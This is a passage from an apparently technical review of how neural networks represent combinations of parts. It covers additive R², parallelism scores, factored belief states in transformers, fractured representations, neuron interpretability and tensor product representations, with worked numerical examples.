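Real networks can also be decodable without being additive. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks from scratch on different shares of the possible combinations of two factors. When training covered 25–75% of the combinations, probes later trained on all combinations decoded both factors perfectly, but the networks' accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60–80%. R² rose above 0.8 only when training covered more than about 75% of the combinations, and accuracy on unseen combinations then exceeded 90% on most datasets.

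### Projecting and whitening

A pretrained model also encodes things that are not on the researcher's list of factors, and these count as errors in raw R². The 2025 paper therefore reported R² only for networks trained from scratch. In the 2026 survey, Uselis and colleagues dealt with the problem by training linear probes for the factor values and projecting each representation onto the span of the probes' weights, which keeps only the part of the representation that the probes use.

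In the example, the probes trained on all four pictures use only the first two units, so projection removes the third unit and raises R² from 0.18 to 1. But that third unit caused a probe to fail on the red square when the square was missing from its training set. A high projected R² therefore shows that the network contains an additive code, but not that a new probe trained on a limited set of examples would recover it.

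The result also depends on which examples we use to train the probes. If we train the colour and shape probes without the red square, their weights tilt towards the third unit, and the projected R² is only 0.11. Something similar may have happened in the survey, where the projected R² rose with the share of combinations used to train the probes, levelled off, and then jumped as the share approached 100%. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute values.

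After projecting, Uselis and colleagues *whiten* the representations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. Otherwise a few strong directions can dominate the score. In one of their examples, a two-dimensional code represents one factor strongly and has only noise where the other should be. Whitening lowers its R² from 0.991 to 0.564. For a very noisy, partly additive code, R² falls from 0.813 to 0.509. An exactly additive code still scores 1, because rescaling a sum gives the same result as rescaling its parts and then adding them.

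Whitening makes R² an unweighted average of each direction's score, so middling values are ambiguous. A code with one perfect factor and one missing factor scores about 0.5, and so does a code in which both factors are half additive. Whitening also hides how large the non-additive part is. Whitening (x, y, 3xy) without projecting it first gives (x, y, xy), which raises R² from 0.18 to 0.67.

### What the survey found

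The survey covered more than two dozen models, with between 22 million and 3.6 billion parameters, from the CLIP and DINO families and from SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP. The three main datasets were dSprites with added colours, photographs of objects on a robot arm, and PUG-Animal, which has computer-drawn animals in various places, sizes and textures. The baseline was a CLIP-style network with random weights.

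The projected and whitened R² was 0.4–0.6 for the trained models and 0.12–0.42 for the baseline, depending on the dataset. The ranges overlap slightly, but every trained model beat the baseline on every dataset. Sums of parts therefore explain a moderate share of what can be decoded with the probes, and some of that share is present without training.

Uselis and colleagues averaged the absolute cosines between the vectors for different values, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel or opposite. Across factors, the average was 0.09–0.12, or an angle of about 84 degrees, compared with 0.32, or about 71 degrees, for the untrained network. Training seems to bring the factors closer to the perpendicular arrangement that the theorem about additive codes requires.

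Within a factor, the average absolute cosine was about 0.54. This is weaker evidence of what the models learned, because the cosine depends partly on how many values a factor has. If a factor has only two values, their centred vectors always point in opposite directions, so the absolute cosine is 1 for any network. Three equally spaced values give 0.5. Several factors in these datasets have only two or three values, and the untrained network also had higher cosines within factors than across them. On ImageNet-AO, where each factor has 80 values, one CLIP model averaged 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between nouns and adjectives.

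The cosines also can't show whether a code is additive. In the code (x, y, 3xy), the vectors for colour and shape are perpendicular, but R² is 0.18. The averages can be computed for any code, so we need R² to measure how much they leave out.

Uselis and colleagues then tested whether models that are more additive generalise better. They trained one linear probe per factor on 10% of the combinations and measured its accuracy on combinations left out of training. On all three datasets, models with a higher R² were more accurate. The relationship persisted when they trained the probes on between 0.1% and 99.9% of the combinations, though it flattened where most models had close to perfect accuracy.

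Part of this correlation may arise only because the same probes determine both numbers. In the four-picture example, the probes that misread the red square also give a low projected R². Uselis and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing the trained probes with CLIP's vectors for captions such as "A picture of a small object", and found the same trend on PUG-Animal and ImageNet-AO. The choice of training combinations therefore can't explain the trend, but a caption vector that points the wrong way could still lower both numbers. Better models might also improve on both measures for unrelated reasons.

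Uselis and colleagues also examined the errors left by the sums and found them spread over many directions, with none dominant. They conclude that the errors have no particular structure. But a network that added a separate correction for every combination, as a lookup table does, could also produce errors spread in this way.

A stricter test is to estimate the value vectors from a few combinations and use them to predict the other combinations. In an additive code, the blue square's vector equals the blue circle's plus the red square's minus the red circle's, so any three determine the fourth. Uselis and colleagues (2025) proved that two combinations per value are enough for a perfect classifier if the code is exactly additive and the value vectors are as independent as possible. When they tried this on pretrained models, the best model on every dataset classified at least one factor with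 over 90% accuracy, but no model was perfect. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes.

### Tree reconstruction error

Plain addition cannot represent order or nesting. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) proposed a more general measure for inputs whose structure is a known tree. The researcher chooses a distance and a rule for combining two vectors into one, then fits the part vectors so that combining them according to each input's tree comes as close as possible to the network's representations. The average remaining distance is the *tree reconstruction error*, and lower values mean a more compositional code.

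When the composition rule is addition and the error is squared distance on a balanced grid, the best part vectors are the factor averages, apart from constants that cancel in the sums. The code (x, y, 3xy) then has an error of 9. Addition would lose the binding of colours to shapes in a scene with a green square followed by a blue triangle, so for such scenes Andreas used the rule Aθ + Bθ′, where θ and θ′ are the two part vectors and A and B are learned matrices. This rule has the same form as Wattenberg and Viégas's scheme for storing a tree in a vector.

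The combining rule, like a readout, has to be restricted in advance. If any function is allowed and every input has its own tree, the search can reach zero error by memorisation, even for code C.

The measure also scores each input, which is useful for language. Andreas applied it to vectors for two-word phrases, with addition as the rule. "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, while "lip service" and "nest egg" had some of the highest. Phrases that people judged to mean what their words suggest tended to have lower errors, but the correlation was modest (−0.34).

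A code can have a low error without being useful. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to play a game in which a speaker describes two objects with a string of symbols and a listener has to reconstruct them. Languages with lower errors had a smaller gap in reward between familiar and new objects (r = 0.50), but they also tended to earn less reward overall (r = 0.57). Many were trivial, since a language that uses the same message every time is perfectly compositional by this measure. A low error also wasn't necessary for generalisation, as two languages with errors of 4.30 and 2.96 earned almost the same reward on new objects, 0.61 and 0.59.

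Some representations are easy to break down into almost any set of parts, so *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) divides the error by the error for randomly assigned attributes. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) adapts the measure to phrases in language models. It uses a parse tree to split each phrase in two, then fits a function that predicts the vector for the whole phrase from the vectors for the two pieces. The pieces' vectors come from the model itself, so there is no search for part vectors.

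### Parallel steps and transfer to new conditions

Sometimes researchers only want to know whether one variable has a consistent direction. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, developed two measures for this while studying monkeys that had learned the correct response to each of four images. The correct responses switched without warning between two sets, called "contexts". Combining context, response and reward gave eight conditions.

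*Cross-condition generalisation* is the accuracy of a linear decoder on conditions left out of its training. An ordinary probe is tested on new examples from the same conditions it was trained on. Bernardi and colleagues trained each decoder on three conditions from each of a variable's two values, tested it on the remaining two conditions, and averaged the accuracy over all such choices.

The *parallelism score* is the average cosine between the vectors from one value of the variable to the other in several conditions. It can be computed without a decoder. Because it may not be obvious which conditions to pair, Bernardi and colleagues try every pairing and report the highest average.

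In the code (x, y, 3xy), the step from blue to red is (2, 0, 6) for squares and (2, 0, −6) for circles. The cosine between these steps is −0.8. If we pair each red shape with the blue version of the other shape, the steps are (2, 2, 0) and (2, −2, 0), and their cosine is 0. The parallelism score is the larger of the two cosines, so it is 0. A colour probe trained only on circles has weights proportional to (1, 0, −3). It scores the red square −8 and the blue square 8, so it misclassifies both.

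When a decoder's accuracy is below 50%, the information is still present but its direction has reversed. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a decoder learned to tell left from right using neural activity related to a person's own position on a screen. Its accuracy was 32% when applied to the position of prey the person had not chosen.

The next table compares four codes. In the fourth column, we train a colour probe on circles and test it on squares.

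| Code | Raw R² | Parallelism score for colour | Accuracy on squares | Can a linear probe read xy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y) | 1 | 1 | 100% | No |
| (x, y, ½xy) | 0.89 | 0.6 | 100% | Yes |
| Code C | 0.67 | 0 | 50% (a guess) | Yes |
| (x, y, 3xy) | 0.18 | 0 | 0% | Yes |

The second code suggests why a network might benefit from being slightly non-additive. Its colour probe still transfers to new shapes, but a linear readout can also compute xy, which separates red squares and blue circles from the other two pictures. No linear readout can do that with a perfectly additive code. Bernardi and colleagues found a similar compromise in the monkeys' brains. Decoders for several variables transferred to new conditions, yet linear decoders could also separate the eight conditions under almost every division into two groups of four. A perfectly factorised code with the same level of transfer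 could not have supported so many readouts.

The parallelism score is convenient when there are only a few conditions, but it ignores noise and the length of the steps. For example, colour still scores 1 when the blue circle in code A is moved to (−1.5, −1), although the resulting code is not additive. Cross-condition generalisation accounts for noise and can help test whether a later computation could reuse the same readout, but it does not show how much of the representation is additive.

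Both measures can distinguish codes that ordinary decoding cannot. After a monkey saw an image, a decoder could read the context from one part of the prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalisation was at chance. Bernardi and colleagues also trained a small network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. A linear decoder trained on the last hidden layer could separate the digits almost perfectly under all 35 ways of dividing them into two groups of four, but it generalised above chance to digits left out of its training only for the two divisions the network had been trained on.

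Cross-condition generalisation for context was lower when the monkeys made mistakes, by 0.107 in the hippocampus. Ordinary decoding fell by 0.069, which was not significant, but the estimate was so uncertain that a real drop could have gone undetected. This is therefore weak evidence that only the geometry mattered.

The parallelism score is also related to behaviour in artificial networks. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) reports that networks with higher scores tended to do better on unseen combinations when the task was to name shapes. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave Llama and Qwen models a text version of the monkeys' task, with made-up words in place of images. In some sessions, a model responded to a single error by switching its answers to the other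 words, and they compared these sessions with those in which it did not.

| Measure for context | Model did not infer the switch | Model inferred the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Generalisation to other words | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Parallelism score | 0.407 | 0.495 |

All three measures were higher when the model inferred the switch. Generalisation was good even though the steps were far from parallel, as with the second code in the previous table.

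Zeng and Wang also trained models to make these steps more parallel, without training them to predict the task's text. The share of sessions with successful inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. This is better evidence that the geometry matters than a correlation would be. But the training grouped the examples by context, response and outcome, which gave the models information about the hidden context that could have helped them in other ways.

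## Do ordinary networks factorise without being designed to?

Pretrained vision models are partly additive, but their training data is too large and varied for researchers to tell why. The question is easier to study with data whose parts the experimenter chose. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated such data from five hidden processes and trained small transformers to predict it.

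### Five processes behind one token

The transformers received sequences of tokens numbered from 0 to 431. Each token encoded five symbols, one from each process. Three processes had three possible symbols and two had four, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, each with its own token. The numbers gave the transformers no information about this structure, so at the start of training, two tokens that shared four symbols were no more alike to a transformer than two that shared none.

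Each process also has a hidden state that affects its future symbols. An ideal predictor can't observe the state, so it has to track how probable each possible state is. With three states there are three probabilities, but they add up to 1, so this belief varies in only two dimensions. (Two of the processes have a more exotic kind of state, borrowed from quantum mechanics, but beliefs about them also vary in two dimensions.)

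There are two natural ways to represent beliefs about all five processes. A *joint* representation has an entry for every combination of states, giving 3⁵ = 243 entries that vary in 242 dimensions. A *factored* representation keeps the five beliefs separate and needs only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. It loses nothing if the beliefs are independent, because multiplying them recovers the joint belief.

Beliefs that start out independent stay independent if the processes are *conditionally independent*. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix that updates the joint belief after token x. The condition is that it splits into one matrix per process,

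T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T₅⁽ˣ⁾,

where ⊗ means that each matrix acts only on its own process. The processes can still influence one another. For instance, the symbol from process 1 may change the rules that process 2 follows. Since the token reveals that symbol, an observer knows which rules apply and can still update the two beliefs separately.

### Ten dimensions or 242?

Shai and colleagues first fitted a linear regression from the activations to the ideal beliefs, and it recovered all five accurately. This doesn't distinguish the two representations. The probability that process 1 is in a given state is a sum of entries in the joint belief, so a linear readout would work on either.

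The number of dimensions does distinguish joint from factored representations. A joint representation would need about 135 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance, while a factored one would need 10. An untrained transformer needed about 100 and a trained one needed 11, or 10 when each process's rules depended on the symbols of earlier processes. The residual stream in these transformers had only 120 units, too few for the joint representation, but transformers with 480 units also ended up close to the factored prediction.

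To find out whether each process had its own part of the space, Shai and colleagues used what they call a *vary-one* analysis:

1. Choose one process and fix the symbol sequences of the other four.
2. Record the activations for many sequences in which only the chosen process's symbols vary.
3. Subtract the average of these activations, which removes the contribution of the four fixed processes.
4. Repeat this for many other fixed sequences, pool the results, and apply PCA. The leading directions form the process's subspace.

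In the four-picture world, varying the colour in code A gives the centred vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for both squares and circles, so colour occupies one dimension. In the non-additive code (x, y, 3xy), varying the colour gives ±(1, 0, 3) for squares and ±(1, 0, −3) for circles, which together span two dimensions. A factor that takes up more dimensions than it should is therefore a sign that the code isn't additive.

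To compare two subspaces, we choose perpendicular unit vectors aᵢ that span the first and bⱼ that span the second, and compute

overlap = (1/d) Σᵢⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ)²,

where d is the dimension of the smaller subspace. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5.

After training, the two leading directions for each process were nearly perpendicular to those for every other process. Two random planes in 120 dimensions would also overlap little (about 0.02), but chance does not explain the result, because the processes' subspaces overlapped substantially before training.

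The separation was not perfect. The dimensions of the five subspaces should add up to 10, but at the 95% threshold they added up to 14, while the pooled data needed 12. The difference between 14 and 12 suggests that some subspaces share directions. The two totals can match even when the subspaces aren't perpendicular, so Shai and colleagues' claim that they match only in that case isn't quite right. For example, two lines at 60 degrees span two dimensions, just as perpendicular lines do, so we need the overlap measure to check the angles.

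Vary-one analysis also requires the experimenter to hold four processes fixed while one varies. This doesn't work when one process's symbols change another's rules. A proposed alternative for such cases is to take the subspaces from the regression weights.

The factored structure already appears in the table where the transformer looks up each token's learned vector. An additive code for the symbols needs two dimensions for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol process, or 12 in total. The trained table had about 12 important dimensions.

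### When factoring loses information

In another experiment, Shai and colleagues made the factored representation lossy by randomly replacing some of the tokens. Suppose there are two hidden switches, each on with probability ½, and a token normally reports the state of both. Half the time, however, one of the four possible tokens, chosen at random, takes its place. If the token reads "both on", the probabilities are as follows:

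| | Both on | Only A on | Only B on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct joint belief | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Rebuilt from separate beliefs | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |

Each switch is on with probability 0.75. But if we learned that A is on, the token would be more likely to be genuine, so B would be more likely to be on too. Separate beliefs about A and B don't capture this connection.

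Shai and colleagues tried noise levels from 0 to 50%. At every level, the transformers' representations shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5% noise, they stayed close to ten. With more noise, they gradually spread into more dimensions as the transformers' predictions improved, though even at 50% the final pattern of variance was closer to the one expected from a factored representation than to the one expected from a joint representation.

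They conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, even when it makes predictions worse. The separate beliefs probably account for most of the possible improvement in prediction, so a simpler explanation may be that training picks up the largest improvements first and the corrections later. Data in which the correlations between processes matter more than the separate beliefs would help to distinguish these explanations.

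Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and carry a state of fixed size, gave weaker results. A plain recurrent network needed about 10 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance with 32 units, and about 16 with 64 units. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, spread its variance over more dimensions even with 32 units. Still, a plain network with 256 units, which is enough for the joint representation, was closer to the factored prediction.

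These networks are all small. The transformers had at most four layers, and most sequences were eight tokens long. The data also really did consist of five parts, and any symbol from one process could occur with any symbol from another. Shai and colleagues argue that large language models face even more pressure to factor, because a joint representation of everything in their training data could never fit. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows the true processes behind ordinary text.

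### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, are much less optimistic about what ordinary training produces. They studied networks that each draw a single picture. The input is a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and the output is its colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the full picture, plus a picture of where each internal unit is active, so we can see the whole computation unit by unit.

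Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then produced the next 15 by changing weights and occasionally adding units or connections. There was no fixed target. In one lineage, the pictures became symmetrical early on, later resembled a face, and eventually showed a skull.

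Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as a standard layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained the same layered architecture from random weights, using gradient descent, to draw the skull. The two skulls look identical, but the unit pictures are very different. In the evolved network, symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different units correspond to the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's units show irregular patchworks, and the two halves match only in the final output.

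Changing individual weights showed a similar contrast. One weight in the evolved network changes the height of the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, such changes usually distort the whole skull. Networks that draw a butterfly and an apple behaved similarly. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem without changing the rest of the apple, while weights in the trained network that change the apple's size also change its stem.

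Two networks can draw the same picture in different ways. For example, a unit that computes x² has the same value at −0.5 and 0.5. If a network uses this unit to draw an eye near each point, changing a later weight moves both eyes together. Another network could draw the same picture with a separate unit for each eye, so that changing a weight could move one eye without the other.

Kumar and colleagues call the second arrangement *fractured*, because separate mechanisms do a job that one could do. A representation is *entangled* if things that should be independent change together, such as the apple's size and stem. Their *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* is that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce both faults, perhaps even in large models.

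### Does the skull tell us about other networks?

The trained network might still be well organised along directions that don't match its units, as in code B. Kumar and colleagues looked along other directions using PCA and found slightly more order, but nothing close to the evolved network. When they changed weights along random directions, which doesn't favour any set of axes, the evolved skull still changed in recognisable ways and the trained one still became distorted. Networks with the more common ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, also looked fractured. These checks make such hidden order unlikely, but they all depend on judging pictures by eye.

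The training data is a bigger problem. We know that a skull's mouth can open, but the network was trained on only one skull. The height of the mouth never varied, so nothing in the data favoured storing it separately. The symmetry was in the data, but a network with enough units can draw the two halves separately without increasing its error. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might produce a more unified representation, and leave this for future work.

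The evolved skull is also an unusual comparison, since it came from a long series of human choices. Gradient descent may not be the main cause of the difference. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target matters more than the algorithm.

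The evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but answered 10 when asked to add three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 answers correctly. Kumar and colleagues reply that more training data may have hidden the fracture without removing it. This is possible, but then a correct answer can't count against their hypothesis, so we have to look inside the network to test it.

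### More images or more combinations?

Uselis and colleagues (2025) tested training sets that fall between a single picture and full coverage. They trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, to name two properties of each image. Each property had n possible values, and each value appeared in training with only k of the n values of the other property. They then tested the network on the remaining combinations.

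With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations but much worse on new ones. On coloured handwritten digits, accuracy at naming the digit dropped by about 78%. Some properties were much easier. For example, accuracy for orientation in one dataset dropped by only 3%.

Using four times as many images of the same combinations hardly helped, and accuracy on new combinations still dropped by 60–80%. But in this test each colour appeared with only one shape (k = 1). If everything red is square, a network can name the colour by recognising the shape, and more pictures of red squares won't correct this. The result shows that extra images can't replace missing combinations, but the test didn't measure how much they would help if the combinations were already fairly varied.

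Training on more combinations improved accuracy on the unseen ones. Adding values also improved it, with one combination per value left out and the number of images fixed. But adding values this way also raises the share of combinations seen in training, from 67% with three values to 90% with ten, so the result doesn't separate the effect of more values from that of better coverage.

When training covered less than 10% of the combinations, even probes trained on every combination decoded the two properties from the networks' representations with less than 80% accuracy. Strongly additive representations appeared above about 75% coverage, and their vectors for the two properties were nearly perpendicular.

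Once a code is additive, the proof by Uselis and colleagues that two combinations per value can be enough applies to new classifiers. Suppose we have seen these six combinations:

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Seen | Seen | |
| Blue | | Seen | Seen |
| Green | Seen | | Seen |

We haven't seen a red triangle, but we can work out its vector:

red triangle = red circle − blue circle + blue triangle.

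The same method gives us the blue square and the green circle. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 combinations would be enough to work out the rest, as long as they linked all the colours and shapes together. If red and blue appeared only with squares and circles, and all the other colours only with other shapes, we could not work out the red triangle this way.

However, the networks needed over three quarters of the combinations to develop such a code, so the saving applies only to classifiers trained afterwards. Few large datasets are likely to cover that many. In LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images from the web, many plausible adjective-noun pairs, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple", are rare or absent.

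### What clean neurons do and don't show

Kumar and colleagues suggested that fractured, entangled circuitry is likely to produce neurons with several unrelated functions. The late-2026 studies of single neurons weaken this part of their case because they found far fewer such neurons than researchers had expected.

Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, an image classifier that had supplied much of the early evidence for mixed neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. With architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things. In language models, some neurons that seem mixed have developed in small steps. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which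 does not contain "iy".

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password cracking and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

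Tigges and colleagues found that a language model depends mostly on its strongest activations. They studied a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. A reply by inneratom-ai, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), measured how many neurons 23 models need to keep the rise in loss within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main job.

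Even if that estimate is right, a network of clean neurons isn't necessarily factorised. Every unit in code C has one clear job, but the code has no reusable parts. A language model could have millions of clear but narrow neurons, each handling a special case. Cammarata found that a general car neuron splits into neurons for specific cars as a network grows, which could be a step towards such narrow neurons. The "John" neuron is better evidence of reuse, because it adds the same vector in two unrelated contexts. Neither finding shows whether a network can combine its neurons correctly in situations it was not trained on.

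### Which conditions could explain the difference?

Much of the disagreement could come from how many combinations the training data covers. Shai and colleagues generated data in which all combinations of symbols could occur, while the skull network was trained on only one mouth and one pair of eyes. The results of Uselis and colleagues fit between these extremes. Kumar and colleagues also expect fracture to be worst where data is sparse, such as at the frontiers of knowledge. A large model could therefore have factorised representations of common properties and fractured ones of rare properties.

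Architecture matters too, since Cammarata made InceptionV1's neurons interpretable without changing its size or data, and recurrent networks factored less sharply than transformers did. But coverage and architecture may not fully explain the different results, because the studies measured different things. Shai and colleagues measured activations, while Kumar and colleagues also changed the weights that produce them. A network could have code A's separate unit for colour but compute its value through one set of weights for squares and another for circles. The representation would be factorised, and vary-one analysis would find a single direction for colour. But the computation behind it would be fractured, so changing a weight in the first set would affect the colour of squares and not circles.

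To test this, researchers could train a network to draw many skulls whose mouths and eyes vary independently, then apply both methods to it. Kumar and colleagues suggest starting with two skulls, then four, then eight.

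## How do networks record which content fills which position?

A sum of word vectors loses word order, just as a sum of colour and shape vectors loses which colour goes with which shape. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" both become dog + bites + man. Adding a vector for each position doesn't help, because (dog + subject) + (man + object) is the same sum as (man + subject) + (dog + object). A network could learn unrelated vectors for "dog as subject" and "dog as object", but it would need a new vector for every pairing of a word with a position.

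### Multiplying content by position

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed another solution, the *tensor product representation*, in the late 1980s. It calls the contents *fillers* and the positions *roles*, and gives each filler a vector f and each role a vector r. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in f by every number in r, which produces a grid of numbers, f rᵀ. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of these grids:

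Σᵢ fᵢ rᵢᵀ.

Let dog = (2, 1), man = (0, 3), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). We leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences. In the table, a semicolon separates the two rows of a grid.

| | Dog bites man | Man bites dog |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's grid | [2 0; 1 0] | [0 0; 3 0] |
| Object's grid | [0 0; 3 3] | [2 2; 1 1] |
| Sum | [2 0; 4 3] | [2 2; 4 1] |

The two sums have the same first column, (2, 4), which is just dog + man. The second column distinguishes the sentences.

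To recover a filler, we multiply the sum by an *unbinding vector*, whose dot product is 1 with its own role vector and 0 with every other role vector. The subject's unbinding vector is (1, −1). Multiplying the first sum by it gives (2 − 0, 4 − 3) = (2, 1), which is the vector for dog. For the second sentence, the same unbinding vector gives (0, 3), the vector for man. The object's unbinding vector is (0, 1), which selects the second column. Exact unbinding vectors exist as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, so the role vectors need at least as many dimensions as there are roles. With fewer dimensions, the recovered filler contains traces of the other fillers.

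The grids can get large. If fillers and roles have 64 numbers each, a grid has 4,096, which is more than many layers have units. Researchers who look for this structure in trained networks therefore flatten the grid into a list and allow a learned matrix W and offset b to resize it:

h = W vec(Σᵢ fᵢ rᵢᵀ) + b.

### Fitting the formula to a trained network

Smolensky's scheme described how a network could represent structure. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested whether ordinary networks learn something like it. Their method works on a network whose encoder turns an input into one vector and whose decoder produces the answer from that vector:

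1. Freeze the trained network.
2. Choose a set of roles, such as positions counted from the left, and list the filler-role pairs in each input.
3. Fit a *tensor product encoder*, which computes the formula above, by adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until its output is as close as possible to the network's own vector.
4. Give this output to the frozen decoder. The *substitution accuracy* is the share of inputs for which the decoder still produces the right answer.

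They began with small recurrent networks that had learned to repeat sequences of up to six digits. For a network that read from left to right, substitution accuracy was over 99% when each role combined the digit's positions from both ends, 87% with positions from the left and 11% with positions from the right. A network that combined digits along a tree matched only roles based on tree positions. A third network, which read in both directions, matched none of the six sets of roles they tried, so the test can fail. (That network was also worse at its task, with an accuracy of 83%.)

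For four sentence encoders of the time, an approximation that gave every word the same role did about as well on most tasks as one that included positions. McCoy and colleagues suggested that these encoders stored a bag of words plus some incomplete information about structure.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, applied the method to recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six tokens. Average substitution accuracy was 99.97% and average R² was 0.94. One reversing network had perfect substitution accuracy even though its R² was only 0.83, so its decoder didn't depend on the variation that the approximation missed.

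Zhang and McCoy also used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. R² was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three models designed to produce one vector per sentence. Ordinary language models have no such vector, so they used the activations at the final full stop, where R² was between 0.64 and 0.74. They did not measure substitution accuracy for the sentences, so these results don't show whether the unexplained variation affects the models' output.

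### Four methods from one formula

Zhang and McCoy also wanted to explain why several popular methods for studying networks work, and derived four of them from the formula.

The first is the additive analogy, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". In a sequence of numbers, changing the second number from 1 to 5 always adds W vec((f₅ − f₁)r₂ᵀ), whatever the other numbers are. It follows that

(2, 1, 7) − (3, 1, 0) + (3, 5, 0) = (2, 5, 7),

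where each sequence stands for its vector. In the recurrent networks, the vector closest to the left-hand side belonged to the right sequence 99.2% of the time. Steps calculated from the fitted encoder worked at least as well.

Unbinding only adds up numbers with fixed weights, so it can be used to build linear probes. In the example with the dog and the man, unbinding the subject and taking the dot product of the result with the vector for dog is the same as weighting the four numbers in the grid by 2, −2, 1 and −1 and adding them up. The score is 5 for "dog bites man" and 3 for "man bites dog". For a real network, Zhang and McCoy first had to approximately reverse W. The probes they built this way were usually close to trained ones, though on one sentence-embedding model their probe for the subject was 89.6% accurate, compared with 99.3% for the trained one.

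Computing one such score for every filler-role pair and setting negative scores to zero gives the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. The sentences have 159 pairs: 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs. Sparse autoencoders built from these pairs reconstructed the models' vectors with an average R² of 0.96, slightly lower than that of trained sparse autoencoders.

The fourth method, *activation patching*, replaces an activation from one input with the corresponding activation from another. For example, a language model might be given the prompt "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the". Patching in activations from the same prompt with "linguist" in place of "actor" can make it answer "linguist". According to the formula, the activations for the two prompts should differ by the vector for "linguist as subject" minus the vector for "actor as subject". Zhang and McCoy used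 this difference to calculate the replacement activations instead of running the model on the "linguist" prompt. Across layers and tokens, the effects of patching in the calculated activations had a correlation above 0.999 with those of ordinary patching in all three language models.

### Does the fit require multiplication?

The derivations are useful, but all four methods would also work on a code that adds an unrelated vector for each filler-role pair. The fitted encoder can represent such a code too. For the sentences, it had at least 128 numbers per filler for 82 words, and four numbers per role for three roles. These are enough that no pair's grid has to be a weighted sum of the others, so W can map each pair to any vector. For sentences with a single template, R² therefore measures much the same thing as the additive R² for images, with subject, verb and object as the three factors.

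A stricter test is to hold out some pairs while fitting the encoder. An encoder that has seen "artist" only as an object can predict "artist as subject" only if the network's vectors for the two are systematically related. When Zhang and McCoy did this, average R² for the sentence-embedding models was 0.95 on sentences with a held-out pair and 0.97 on the others. But the other words in the sentences with a held-out pair were in familiar roles, which would keep R² high. On the digit sequences, substitution accuracy was still 94%.

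*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, explains why a single new pair is too easy a test. If a vector reveals which items are present and where all but one of them go, the last item must go in the remaining place. With n new pairs, a guess at the remaining placements has a 1 in n! chance of being right, or one in six for three pairs. If Zhang and McCoy drew their test sequences at random, about 88% of them contained only one new pair.

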